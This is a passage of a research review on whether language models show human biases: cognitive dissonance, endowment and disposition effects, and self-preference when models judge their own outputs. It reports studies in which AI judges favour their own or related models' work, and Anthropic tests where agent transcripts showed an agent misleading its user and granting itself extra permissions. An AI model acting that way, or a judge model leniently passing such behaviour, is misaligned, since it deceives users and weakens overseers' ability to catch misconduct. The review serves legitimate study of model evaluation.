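Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people work out what they think by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. The theory doesn't require stored attitudes or conflict. After the summary, the model only infers what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what such a person would do.

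Matyas and colleagues ran these procedures on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with 50 simulations per condition. Their version of the 1959 experiment used payments of $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. The table shows the participants' ratings of how enjoyable the task was, on the original scale from −5 to 5.

| Participant | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
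| Festinger procedure | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson procedure | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem procedure | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Gemma 2 without a procedure | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

All three procedures resulted in higher ratings after the small payment, as in humans, so one cannot tell from the ratings which process produced them. The same is true of GPT-4o's ratings of Putin.

The procedures did give different results when the simulated participants first wrote about a value that was important to them. Under the Aronson procedure, writing about any such value reduced the change of opinion, because it reassured the participants that they were good people. Under the other two, it reduced the change only if the value was relevant to the task, such as helpfulness. A similar experiment on GPT-4o would give some indication of which procedure its behaviour resembles.

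Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until the three procedures gave the expected results, so the agreement with the 1959 figures is not evidence that any of the theories is true. Some simulated participants had turned the pegs as an exercise in mindfulness and enjoyed it, so the researchers inserted a memory that the task was tedious. They also had to state repeatedly that $5 was a small sum and $200 a generous one. Without these additions, the participants often agreed to lie whatever the payment, because the experimenter seemed to need help.

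Even then, the Festinger procedure did not always change people's opinion of the task. In the researchers' worked example, a character named Priya eases the conflict by deciding that $5 is a fair price for a small favour. People may do the same, and a psychologist who measures only their opinion of the task would find no change and might wrongly conclude that they felt no dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues warn that with so many ways to reduce dissonance, the theory may become impossible to refute.

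Gemma 2 without a procedure rated the task 0.75 to 0.93 points higher after telling someone that it was enjoyable than in the control condition, a difference of at least four standard errors. Matyas and colleagues nonetheless report that it showed no change of attitude in any condition. It did not show the effect of the small payment, but the higher ratings look like the basic shift in the Putin studies, in which ratings follow what the model has just said. The payment itself might also have raised the ratings, since the control group received none.

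Of the three theories, Bem's seems to fit GPT-4o best. The Festinger and Aronson procedures need an existing attitude for the essay to contradict, and GPT-4o had hardly any. In the pilot study, after writing the essay on statistics, it rated Putin's leadership just under 4 out of 7, almost exactly "neither good nor bad". Bem's procedure needs only a record of what the writer did and the circumstances, and the transcript contains both. It would also produce a larger shift after a free choice, because an observer can learn more about the writer from a voluntary essay than from a compulsory one.

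### Newer models

The evidence that choice matters comes from GPT-4o and may not hold for current models. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, gave several models prompts based on cognitive dissonance and found that the models contradicted themselves, which does not by itself show that their views changed.

Wang and Koch's results are a better guide to newer models, although their experiment did not involve essays or offer the models a choice. Presenting a position as the model's own affected newer models far less than GPT-4o. If the effect of choice on GPT-4o depended on similar cues about whose view the essay expressed, that effect has probably shrunk in newer models too. The basic shift towards an essay's content may have shrunk less, because it does not depend on who wrote the essay.

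## Do language models show an endowment effect?

People usually ask for more when they sell a thing than they offer when they buy it. To test whether ownership also raises the price a language model puts on a thing, researchers have to tell the model that it owns the thing or give it something to hold in a simulated market, because a mug can't be in the transcript the way a model's own essay can. In the most direct test, models asked for less when selling than they offered when buying.

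### Coins and management decisions

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The model tended to avoid definite answers to questions about money, so the researchers asked it to take the perspective of a coin collector. The collector found an extremely rare coin two years ago and has just found the only other one, which is identical. A museum asks for one of the two. GPT-3.5 kept the coin found first in 37 of 40 conversations, and 34 of 40 people did the same.

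Suri and colleagues count this as an endowment effect, but the collector owns both coins, so the question compares long ownership with short ownership. It also involves no prices. GPT-3.5's most common reason for keeping the older coin was its "sentimental value", which is a good guess at what a collector would say, and the model could give that answer without being attached to the coin. It also cited the older coin's historical significance as a reason to keep it in three conversations and to donate it in three others, so its stated reasons are a poor guide to what produced the choice.

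Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias. Each test put the model in the position of a manager and compared its answers to two versions of a question. For most biases, the score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers, and $k$ is 1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the two answers were the same.

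GPT-4o's average score for the endowment effect was 0.06, which corresponds to asking about 6 per cent more to sell something than it would pay to buy it. People in the human meta-analysis asked for an average of 3.28 times what they would pay, which would score 0.70. The comparison is rough because the models chose their answers from fixed scales, but the effect was clearly small. Averaged over all 20 models, the endowment effect ranked 27th of the 30 biases.

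GPT-4o scored 0.62 on the survey's test of loss aversion, so a strong aversion to losses does not seem to have produced a large endowment effect. However, a high score on this test does not necessarily show loss aversion. The test offered a choice between a certain gain and a coin toss that would either win more than twice that amount or lose the same amount. An even chance of winning $25 or losing $10 is worth only $7.50 on average, so even someone who is not loss averse could prefer a certain $10. The toss is worth more on average only when the prize is more than three times the certain gain.

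### The reversed price gap

In *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models directly for prices of everyday goods such as a notebook, a USB drive, a small umbrella, a raffle ticket and a new, plain white mug without a logo. In the selling version, they told the model "You have just been given this brand new item" and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the buying version, they told the model that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would pay.

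The researchers tested Qwen3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, which are all open-weight and mostly small. In the neutral condition, every model asked for less as a seller than it offered as a buyer.

Across all the goods, the smaller Qwen3 model, Qwen3-4B, had an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. Its selling price was about two-thirds of its buying price, whereas the students in the Cornell mug markets asked for more than twice what they would pay. People who ask for more than they would pay miss some worthwhile trades, but an agent that traded at Qwen3-4B's prices could lose money indefinitely, because someone could repeatedly sell it an item for $7.89 and buy the item back for $5.17, keeping $2.72 each time.

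Tak and colleagues then tried to shift the prices by inducing emotions. Earlier experiments had found that sadness lowers people's selling prices and raises their buying prices, while disgust lowers both. The researchers either prompted the model to act as a person who feels the emotion or added a steering vector, a set of numbers that represents the emotion, to the model's internal activity as it processed text. The table gives the average prices for Qwen3-4B.

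| Condition | Selling price | Buying price | Selling minus buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $5.17 | $7.89 | −$2.72 |
| Sadness, prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 | −$2.99 |
| Sadness, steering vector | $5.21 | $9.95 | −$4.74 |
| Disgust, prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 | −$1.64 |
| Disgust, steering vector | $4.12 | $10.14 | −$6.02 |

The selling price stayed below the buying price in every condition. Only the disgust prompt moved both prices in the directions seen in people. The steering vector for disgust raised the buying price by more than $2, although disgusted people offer less.

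### Fair prices and personal values

Loss aversion cannot explain a gap in this direction. In Chapman and colleagues' formulas, the selling price divided by the buying price equals $\lambda^2$, the square of the weight of a loss relative to a gain, so for Qwen3-4B

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\text{WTA}}{\text{WTP}}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.17}{7.89}} = 0.81$$

This would mean that losses matter less to the model than gains. But when Tak and colleagues offered it coin tosses with various wins and losses, it weighed the two about equally, which should have produced no gap.

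The researchers first suspected that the model interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried two new selling prompts. Qwen3-4B's selling price was $3.84 when the owner wanted to get rid of the item and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The gift price was higher, as expected, but both prices were far below $7.89 and also below the $5.17 from the original prompt. The pattern was also less consistent than Tak and colleagues suggest. With the steering vector for sadness, the price was lower in the gift version ($3.97) than in the other ($5.23).

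Tak and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training models to be helpful leads them to answer with a fair price instead of a personal value. Suppose that Qwen3-4B's fair price for an average item is $6.53, halfway between its two prices. If it gave that price both as buyer and as seller, there would be no gap. Its actual prices each favour the other side by $1.36, since it charges $5.17 when it sells and pays $7.89 when it buys. To explain the gap, training would therefore have to make the model generous as well as fair.

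The words "minimum" and "maximum" alone may produce the gap. A model that has learned that goods like these cost between $5 and $8 may answer near the bottom of that range when asked for a minimum and near the top when asked for a maximum. People who are unsure of a thing's value do the reverse, according to the theory of cautious utility. The two new selling prompts could not test this, because both still asked for a minimum. Researchers could instead give the model a list of prices and ask whether it would trade at each one, as the Cornell experimenters did with their students.

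These results also suggest that models don't simply repeat the findings of famous experiments. The models' training text very probably includes accounts of the mug experiments, and the prompts closely resemble them, but none of the models gave the textbook answer. Larger models might give it.

### Selling winners

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, April 2026) tested agents in a simulated market. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, then traded for 20 rounds. The agents ran on 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. Cash earned 5 per cent interest per round, and each share paid an average of 0.7 units per round. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units. A share was therefore worth 14 units throughout, because 14 units of cash also earned 0.7 per round. The agents' instructions stated this value.

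The agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the latest price was above the average price they had paid. The difference was 3.3 points after Ouyang and Sui adjusted for the agents' own price forecasts. This is the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell assets that have gained value more readily than those that have lost value.

The disposition effect is a different bias from the endowment effect, and a person could have either without the other. The endowment effect makes owners value a thing more than non-owners do, so it should make them slow to sell winners and losers alike. The disposition effect makes owners quicker to sell what has risen above the price they paid than what has fallen below it. Ouyang and Sui could not have detected an endowment effect because every agent began with the same four shares. A share market is also an unlikely place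 to find one, since the Cornell students showed no such effect with tokens that had a stated cash value.

The evidence for the disposition effect itself has a weakness. Ouyang and Sui treated each agent's first four shares, which were free, as if the agent had bought them at 14. For an agent that never bought more, a "gain" therefore meant only that the price was above 14. Shares are overpriced above 14, so a sensible trader would sell them whatever they had cost. Adjusting for forecasts may not solve this, because an agent's forecast of the price can differ from its view of what the share is worth. The sample prompt also lists only the previous round's trades, so an agent might not know what it had paid earlier unless it had noted it.

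In the 2024 survey, Malberg and colleagues found a strong tendency in the opposite direction on their test of the disposition effect. Both studies tested GPT-4o and a few other models, but the tasks were very different, so it is still unclear whether models have this bias.

### Endowment wording in an auction

Nobody knows what a mug should be worth to a model. Zhu, Shah and Parkes avoided this problem in *Engineering Simplicity* (September 2026) by telling each bidder in an auction exactly what the prize was worth to it, up to $49. Three bidders submitted secret bids, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid the full value, because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays.

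The main experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which were all old models by then. On average, they bid $2.67 less than the prize was worth to them. When the prompt instead gave bidders an initial sum of money and described the payment as a deduction "from your endowment", the average bid fell to $3.40 below value. The average size of the error, in either direction, rose from $3.13 to $4.00, but this increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 20 prompts.

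Zhu and colleagues describe the lower bids as the opposite of what a naive application of loss aversion would predict, but the prediction depends on what the bidder stands to lose. If bidders already thought of the prize as theirs, loss aversion should make them bid more to keep it. But the prompt gave them money, not the prize, and loss aversion about money predicts lower bids. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about whether owning something makes a model value it more.

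The auctions show how much a model's price can depend on habits from other settings. Many of the short plans the models wrote before bidding proposed bidding just under the full value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but not under these rules. GPT-4o planned to bid below value about two-thirds of the time under both sets of rules. Buyers in the mug experiment, by contrast, offered generous prices. The two studies mostly used different models, but the auction prompts may also have evoked bargaining more strongly than a question about the price of a mug did.

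This pattern is mostly absent in newer models. When the rules were described in the usual way, bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the best bid by an average of 3 cents. But when the prompt called the second-highest bid the bidder's "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, and many of its plans contained a correct strategy for a different kind of auction.

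### What a stated price can show

An experimenter can make a student trade at the price they name for a mug, but usually nothing follows when a model names a price. Tak and colleagues reprint Qwen3-4B's reasoning about whether it would prefer $20 or $30. The model wrote several times that it could not receive money, considered answering "Indifferent", and finally chose the $30. A price that comes from reasoning like this is evidence of what the model takes to be a suitable answer. Such evidence is useful if people let models buy and sell for them, but it is weak evidence of how reluctant a model would be to give something up.

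The reversed gap isn't explained by the question being hypothetical, because Thaler's survey about the deadly disease was also hypothetical and produced a very large gap in the usual direction. People who answer such questions can draw on their experience of owning and losing things, whereas a model has only what others have written about those experiences.

A better test would use something that affects what the model can do next, such as a budget, a tool or a plan for a task it has to finish. Suppose that a debugging tool raises an agent's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 60 to 70 per cent, and that 20 extra attempts at running the code have the same effect. An agent that chooses trades only to maximise its success rate should trade up to 20 attempts for the tool and give it up for anything more than 20. If it would trade only 20 attempts to get the tool but would not give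 it up for fewer than 40, owning the tool has doubled its value to the agent. The experimenters would have to tell the agent these success rates, because uncertainty about the tool's value could produce a gap on its own. They would also have to carry out the trades, so that an agent that traded away its tool had to work without it.

A simpler version would follow Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate. The experimenters would randomly give each agent one of two equally useful tools and offer a swap before it started work. Without an endowment effect, the tool an agent was given should not affect which one it ends up with. Every agent would need the instructions for both tools, since an agent with instructions only for its own tool would have a good reason to keep it.

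Agents might also refuse to swap because doing nothing is the default. To check this, the experimenters could have some agents decide on behalf of another agent that holds the tool. If these agents refused as often as agents that held the tool themselves, owning the tool could not be the reason. If the agents were trading plans instead of tools, someone else should write the plans, because a model might keep its own plan out of a preference for its own work.

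## Do language models overrate their own work when authorship is hidden?

In Norton and colleagues' study of the IKEA effect, people who folded paper frogs and cranes bid more than four times as much for their own work as other people bid for it. The closest match in language models is self-preference in model judges, because researchers can again compare how the maker and outsiders judge the same item. But the paper folders knew which work was theirs. A model judge in a blind evaluation isn't told which answers are its own, so only the text can lead it to favour them.

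### Two early explanations

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked language models to choose between news summaries, including some the models had written. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), models that were better at recognising their own text tended to prefer it more strongly. This suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it, although some other difference between models could increase both recognition and preference.

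In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked self-preference to familiar wording. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found GPT-4 significantly favoured its own answers, and that model judges rated answers with low perplexity higher than people did. On this account, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, because it prefers text that it finds predictable.

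To measure perplexity, researchers give the model a finished text and record the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The model writes nothing, so the method works for text by any author. For a text of $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.016 and the perplexity is 2.8, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If an unusual synonym with a probability of 0.004 replaces the third token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 8.9.

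A model's own answers still tend to have low perplexity, meaning the model finds them predictable, when it reads them as a judge, although the instructions then differ from the request that produced them. But low perplexity can also be a sign of quality, since garbled text is both unpredictable and bad. The comparison with human raters matters because if model judges reward predictable text more than people do, the quality of the text is probably not the only reason.

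### When a high mark is deserved

The main difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a model that gives better answers is right to prefer them. When Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4 per cent of comparisons. The other seven judges also ranked its answers highly, about second out of eight on average, so at least some of that preference may reflect the quality of the answers.

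Roytburg and colleagues therefore start by subtracting the rate at which a model deserves to win:

$$\text{bias} = \text{SP} - \text{Acc}$$

SP is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer over one from a reference model. Acc is the share of questions on which its own answer is actually better. The researchers can check this directly for mathematics and code, but for open-ended tasks they mostly rely on a majority vote of three other models, which may be wrong but have no answer of their own to favour.

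The bias has two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{(1-\text{Acc}) \times \text{ILSP}}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{\text{Acc} \times (1-\text{LSP})}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same probability when its answer is better.

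In an invented example, a judge has the better answer on 60 out of 100 questions. It votes for itself on 90 per cent of those questions and 40 per cent of the rest. SP is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A judge that often failed to recognise its good answers could have a bias of zero and still give itself a lot of unearned credit, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on unearned credit.

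A judge can give its own wrong answer undeserved credit without favouring its own work. If it answered a question wrongly, it probably finds that question hard, so it may also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it guessed at random between the two, it would choose its own wrong answer half the time.

To allow for this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and ask the judge to compare it with the same reference answer:

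$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the answer in brackets. The researchers average $\Delta s$ over the questions for which they can find a suitable replacement. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means worse than the reference.

Suppose the judge in the invented example, which backs its own wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, backs the other model's wrong answer 35 per cent of the time. Then only 5 of the 40 points are self-preference. Across all 100 questions, self-preference accounts for 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 of the 16 points of unearned credit.

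Chen and Risen raised the same kind of objection to the free-choice experiment, that a person's choice can reflect a preference they already had. Similarly, a judge model can vote for its own answer because that answer is better, or because the model cannot tell which is better.

### How much of the effect survived

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. They attribute that share to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The table gives some of the results, each for one judge on one dataset. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and AlpacaEval of open-ended requests.

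| Judge | Task | Backed its own wrong or worse answer | Difference from another model's wrong or worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
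| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The average reduction of 89.6 per cent makes self-preference look rarer than it is, because it includes reductions of more than 100 per cent from judges that backed another model's wrong answer more often than their own. Among the 28 results that stayed significant, the control removed about three-quarters of the effect. Llama 3.3 70B backed its own wrong exam answers 65 per cent of the time and other models' wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, a large difference for any developer who uses the model to check its own work. But that result comes from only 58 questions, because the model got few wrong.

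With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both favoured other models' inferior news summaries over their own inferior ones. This is a problem for the original account, because Panickssery and colleagues used the same kind of summaries and GPT-4 was one of their judges. However, GPT-4 may have been choosing better summaries rather than underrating its own. The replacements for its summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and could be better than GPT-4's even if they lost to the reference.

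Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that two losing answers may differ in quality, and they ran several checks for this. In one, they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This also addresses the concern that a judge may favour its own wrong answer simply because it still rates that answer as correct. When both candidates give the same wrong answer, the judge can prefer one only for its reasoning or wording.

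They ran this check on 11 judges, using the mathematics, coding and exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B was still 13 percentage points more likely to back its own version than the other model's equally wrong one, Qwen2.5-32B 12 points and Qwen2.5-72B 8 points. The other eight judges showed no preference or slightly preferred the other model's version.

### Rankings by newer judges

The judges in that study are all old models now. Ansari and colleagues tested much newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers. The researchers hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and told the models not to guess who had written them.

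Their main measure is the average place that the other seven judges give an answer, minus the place that its author gives it:

$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it, and $r_k$ is the rank it gets from each other judge. Every judge ranks the same answer, so the comparison controls for how well the model writes. The average difference was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The first two columns of figures in the table follow from the differences and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report.

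| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

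GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers close to the top, although the other judges considered them slightly below average. The Qwen models also ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, though still near the bottom.

Uncertainty could explain some of these differences but not the largest ones. A judge that ranked the answers at random would give each an average place of 4.5. This would move weak answers up, which may account for the Qwen results. But it would move strong answers down, whereas Terra and Opus 5 ranked their own strong answers even higher. Random ranking also wouldn't move Sol's answers from 4.7 to 1.7.

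The effect was about the same size (1.26 places) when the judges ranked a sample of answers without a list of criteria. In 200 simulated consultations, where each model played a doctor speaking to a patient, the effect was smaller, averaging between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. A judge can score every answer strictly and still favour its own, so an evaluation that compares raw scores from different judges could mistake a strict judge for an unbiased one.

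Ansari and colleagues had not finished a blind review by physicians, so it is unclear whose rankings are more accurate. Sol may overrate its own answers, or the other seven judges may underrate them for a shared reason. For example, judges in this experiment tended to prefer longer answers, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places.

### Equal answers and objective criteria

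Other blind tests find that some models do not favour their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired those whose scores differed by no more than 0.25.

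Each model judged pairs of responses that included its own, seeing each pair once in each order. Yang and colleagues counted a preference only if the model chose its own response both times. They then took the rate of these preferences and subtracted the rate at which the model chose a designated response both times in pairs written entirely by others.

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of others and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own response 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent.

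The subtraction probably does not remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either response in a pair written by outsiders can be the designated one, so a preference for long responses raises the rate when the longer one is designated as much as it lowers the rate when the shorter one is. The baseline therefore mostly reflects how consistently a model judges when the order changes. A model that prefers long responses would still appear to favour itself if it writes long ones, and to disfavour itself if it writes short ones.

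Style should matter less when the criteria leave no room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether an output met a precise requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a particular test of computer code. A program could check the right answer. The researchers looked only at requirements that the output had failed, and calculated

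$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that passes 15 per cent of its own failed outputs and 10 per cent of other models' failed outputs has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is very lenient.

On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two. On code, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

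GPT-5 could have such a high ratio without passing most of its own faulty code. It was right in 97 per cent of its verdicts overall, so it passed very few failures by unrelated models, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. The two sets of failures also differ. GPT-5 presumably fails on problems that are hard or that it has misunderstood, and the same misunderstanding could lead it to approve the result. Weaker models make many mistakes that GPT-5 can easily spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but this difference between the failures probably explains much of a ratio as large as 20.

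The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges, which could change its rank among leading models. Llama 4 Maverick was harder on itself than on others, with a ratio of 0.71.

A model's bias can differ from one test to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own work more than any other model did in Yang and colleagues' test, favoured it when judging code, and showed no clear bias on simple instructions or medical criteria. A developer who wants to know whether a judge is biased therefore needs to test it on the task it will be used for.

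### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic has tested its models for self-preference because it uses them to review transcripts of other Claude models. If this preference makes the reviews too lenient, the company may miss bad behaviour.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that automatically writes and runs tests of model behaviour. In its test of self-preference, a model makes a subjective decision in which one option is connected with the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models, as Anthropic had found in an earlier evaluation.

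In April 2026, Anthropic published a different test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model. A small Claude model produced transcripts of an AI agent at work, and in some of them the agent misled its user or gave itself extra permissions. Each model under test read either that Claude had produced the transcripts or that another company's model had, and then scored them for safety on a ten-point scale.

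Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it read that the agent was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more lenient by less than 0.2 points. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and not significant.

These results are encouraging, but neither test hid authorship. Anthropic used transcripts from a model it was not testing, so that no judge could recognise its own writing. Its test therefore measured how a judge responds to a statement about authorship, but not how it responds to familiar wording. So the low scores for Opus 4.6 are compatible with the blind rankings, in which the later Opus 5 ranked its own answers almost one place higher than other judges did.

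### Recognition, familiarity or shared standards

If a judge model favours only text it recognises as its own, it should score a related model's answers like any other model's. If the cause is familiar wording, it should also show some preference for related models, which often have similar training data.

In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, judges ranked answers from their own family, meaning their own and those of the other model from the same company, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each judge's own answers and so cannot separate the two effects. However, combining it with the main result gives a rough estimate of each. Let $a$ be a judge's average preference for its own answers and $b$ its preference for its relative's answers, both compared with judges from other families. Then

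$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 1.27 \qquad\qquad a - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation contains $b/7$ because one of the seven other judges in the main result is the relative. Solving the equations gives a preference of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for its relative's. Judges therefore favour a relative's answers nearly as much as their own, which counts against recognition of one's own text as the main cause. It does not rule recognition out, since a judge could mistake a relative's style for its own.

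Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a similar bias in 12 models that write and judge image captions. After they adjusted for the quality of each model's captions and how highly each judge scored captions in general, all 12 judges favoured their own captions. Some also favoured related models' captions. The captions were single sentences, so even a short text seems to carry enough of a model's habits for a judge to prefer it.

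Some evidence also suggests that recognition plays a part. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. Self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked each one separately. They suggest that direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to pick out its own work, but it would also make any difference in style more obvious.

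A third possibility is that a model writes and judges by the same standards. If it has learned that a good medical answer lists every exception, it will write answers that do so and rate them highly. Ansari and colleagues mention a preference for certain kinds of evidence as one possible cause. Shared standards would produce all the blind results for newer models without any tendency to favour an answer because of who wrote it.

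This explanation cannot apply to people who assemble an IKEA box to the company's design, but it could apply to a model, which designs its own answer. Chae and colleagues used ready-made story ingredients, which makes their task more like assembling the box, but the model still picks the ingredients, so its taste can guide both the selection and the later judgement.

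## What changes when a model can tell that the work is its own?

A model in a blind test may favour its own answers only because it writes and judges with the same preferences. To measure the added effect of a sign of ownership, researchers keep the item the same and change only the sign. The sign can be a label, the item's place in the transcript, or the name the experimenters give the model.

### Story ingredients with true and false labels

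Chae and colleagues began their experiment on ready-made story ingredients with a blind test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections, for a total of 300 sets. Every model then scored every set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, which gave its own sets 4.88 and the others 3.79. But nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's sets among the best. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the equation

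$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{maker}} + u_{\text{set}}$$

Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the set and 0 if another model did. The three $u$ terms account for how generously the judge marks, how good the maker's sets usually are, and how good this set is. After these adjustments, $\beta_S$ is the number of extra points judges give their own sets.

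With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was 0.18. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given one of two neighbouring scores at least 81 per cent of the time on each criterion. A judge that gives almost everything a high mark will overrate any poor sets of its own, even if it doesn't favour them.

Chae and colleagues' conclusion that self-preference disappears under these controls is a little too strong. When they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was still 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. That is compatible with no self-preference, but also with a fairly large effect. The effect also varied a good deal between judges, so some may favour their own sets while others mark them down.

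Even so, the finding is some evidence against shared taste as a general explanation, because a model that chose ingredients by its own taste should have liked what was made from them. It is weaker evidence against a preference for familiar wording, since all the sets drew on the same sentences.

For the second experiment, the researchers matched each judge's own sets with sets by other models that the judge had scored about equally in the blind test, forming 40 pairs per judge. The judge then scored each set separately, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with a label that credited "another language model". The table gives the average scores.

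| Who made the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

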